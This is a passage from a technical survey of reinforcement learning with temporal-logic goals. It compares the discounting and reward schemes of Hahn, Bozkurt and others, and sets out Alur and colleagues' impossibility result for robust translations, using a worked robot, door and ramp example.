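As gamma rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The sum is smallest when 1 − gamma = √(2d/L), where it equals 2·√(2dL). For L = 1,000, keeping the total loss to at most 0.05 requires d to be about 0.0000003, with gamma = 0.999975. For any fixed d above zero, the bound becomes useless when L is large enough.

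### Reward schemes that are correct in the limit

Several methods for learning temporal-logic goals have a parameter that must be close enough to 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) turns such goals into reachability goals. It translates the formula into an automaton whose runs satisfy the goal if they take accepting transitions infinitely often. After each accepting transition, the run moves to a new target state with probability 1 − ζ. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions therefore reaches the target with probability 1, while a run with only m of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζ^m, which is small if ζ is close to 1.

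If ζ is too small, a learner can choose a policy that is certain to fail. Suppose a robot should return to its charger infinitely often, and on one route it gets lost for good with probability 0.001 after each visit. The robot is certain to get lost eventually, but with ζ = 0.99 it reaches the new target first with probability 0.91. A learner would therefore choose this route over one that fails with probability 0.1 at the start and is safe from then on. It would choose the second route only if ζ were above about 0.991. Alur and colleagues point out that the necessary value depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and that in practice users pick a large default.

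This scheme does not change the value of a plain reachability goal. A robot at the original target keeps taking accepting transitions until it moves to the new target, so "always door" has value u/(u + v) for every ζ and remains just as sensitive. Yang and colleagues state that their learnability proof also applies to Hahn's scheme, but it does so only if the learner discounts ordinary steps as well.

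*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds such discounting into the rewards. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − gamma_B and discounts later rewards by gamma_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts later rewards by gamma. As gamma tends to 1, so does gamma_B, but slowly enough that (1 − gamma)/(1 − gamma_B) tends to 0. The score of every memoryless policy then converges to its probability of satisfying the goal.

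The values of the two discount factors matter when accepting states are far apart. A robot that repeats a 100-step loop, passing the charger once each time, satisfies the goal with certainty. Its score at the charger is only 0.016 when both factors are 0.99, but 0.91 when gamma_B = 0.99 and gamma = 0.99999.

Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that, when gamma is above some threshold, every policy that is optimal for the discounted rewards maximises the probability of satisfying the goal. They take the smallest positive difference between the success probabilities of two policies, and choose gamma so that each policy's discounted score is within half that difference of its success probability. Both the difference and the necessary gamma depend on the unknown MDP.

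They tested the method on two grid problems with gamma = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes. In the first, the robot learned to take a longer route that was certainly safe instead of a shorter one with a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe state. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1, so no transition was rare. For a reachability goal, the scheme is the same as ordinary discounting. With their gamma, the robot would choose the door over the ramp if u were 0.001, but not if u were 0.00005.

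*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines this kind of threshold for general rewards, calling it the Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is optimal for a gamma above the threshold stays optimal as gamma approaches 1. The paper proves that such a threshold exists in every finite MDP. With a reward of 1 for each step at the target, the robot's Blackwell discount factor is the 0.99989 found above. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) shows that if a threshold works for every MDP obtained by fixing one player's policy in a two-player game, it also works for the game. More recent reward schemes still depend on the MDP. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves only that a suitable discount factor and a suitable upper limit on rewards exist.

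Some methods, such as the eventual discounting described in *DeepLTL* (2024), avoid the penalty for delay by discounting only at accepting states. A run that reaches the target scores gamma + gamma² + …, or gamma/(1 − gamma), no matter when it arrives, and a run that never reaches it scores 0. A planner with a correct model then chooses the door for every positive u when v = 0, even at gamma = 0.99. But a policy's score is now a constant times its probability of reaching the target, so it is as sensitive to model errors as the original goal. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) notes that later versions of Bozkurt's scheme set one discount factor to 1, and that their value equations then have several solutions. For a door with u = v = 0, the equation is again x = x.

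### Why no fixed translation is robust

Alur and colleagues show that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot choose discounted rewards that are guaranteed to work, even if the learner finds an exactly optimal policy. Once the designer fixes the rewards and discount factor, there is some t such that nearly all the discounted reward comes from the first t steps. A slow enough door will almost certainly stay shut for those t steps, so it scores almost the same as a door that never opens. The rewards must give a reliable ramp a higher score than a door that never opens, so they also give a slightly unreliable ramp a higher score than the slow door, even though the slow door is certain to open eventually.

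Their second theorem covers a larger class of surrogate goals. A step-by-step translation may add states, actions, memory and random events, but it takes at most one step in the original MDP for each step in the new one, and its design cannot depend on the transition probabilities. The schemes of Hahn and Bozkurt are of this kind once the user has fixed their parameters. A translation is robust if, for every MDP and every epsilon, there is some epsilon′ above zero such that every epsilon′-optimal policy for the new goal yields an epsilon-optimal policy for the old one. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust step-by-step translation turns safety goals into goals that are themselves robust, such as discounted rewards. They note that the same is true of reachability, and the door can take the place of their safety example:

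1. Compare a door with u = v = 0 to one with u = delta and v = 0. The translation adds the same states, actions and rewards in both cases, and the two new MDPs are again delta-close.
2. Take an optimal policy for the new goal when u = delta. Since the new goal is robust, this policy is also epsilon′-optimal for the new goal when the door never opens, provided delta is small enough.
3. Since the translation is robust, the corresponding policy for the robot is epsilon-optimal when the door never opens. For epsilon below 0.9, it must therefore take the ramp with positive probability after some number of failed pushes.
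4. A robust translation also turns optimal policies into optimal policies. The robot's policy is therefore optimal when u = delta, which means that it never takes the ramp. This contradicts step 3.

The theorem does not follow from the impossibility of a PAC guarantee, because in the theorem epsilon′ may depend on the transition probabilities. The translation into long-run average rewards is not a counterexample, because average rewards are not robust. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust translation into discounted rewards exists if one step in the new MDP may correspond to any number of steps in the original. They add that such a translation could be hard to use, because there might be no limit on how long a single step in the new MDP takes.

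### When the surrogate is the real goal

Sometimes the user's actual goal has a deadline. If the robot's battery lasts 500 steps, success at step 2,000 is worthless, and a time limit of 500 describes the task exactly. With u = 0.001 and v = 0, the best plan is to push 499 times and then take the ramp, which succeeds with probability 0.939. "Always door", which is optimal without a deadline, succeeds in time with probability only 0.394.

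A discounted goal is exact if the task has the same probability of ending at each step, for example because the robot might break down. If this probability is 1 − gamma, the discounted score is the probability of reaching the target before the task ends. A breakdown rate of one in 10,000 steps corresponds to gamma = 0.9999, and the door with u = 0.001 is then slightly better than the ramp. A default of gamma = 0.99 would describe a robot that breaks down after 100 steps on average. Users may also prefer early success, and Alur and colleagues count this preference among the advantages of discounted LTL.

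For a reachability goal, the surrogate score is never higher than the probability of reaching the target, so a policy with a discounted score of 0.89 in the true MDP reaches the target with probability at least 0.89. For a safety goal, the score is never lower than the probability of satisfying the goal, and it can be much higher. The agent that stays in the good state with probability 0.9999 at each step has a GLTL score of 0.9991 when mu = 0.9, but it is certain to leave that state eventually.

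Time limits are a poor substitute for goals about endless repetition. Alur and colleagues point out that in a logic for finite runs, "always eventually charger" and "eventually always charger" both require only that the robot be at the charger at the last step. A patrol robot could therefore satisfy either formula with a single visit at the end.
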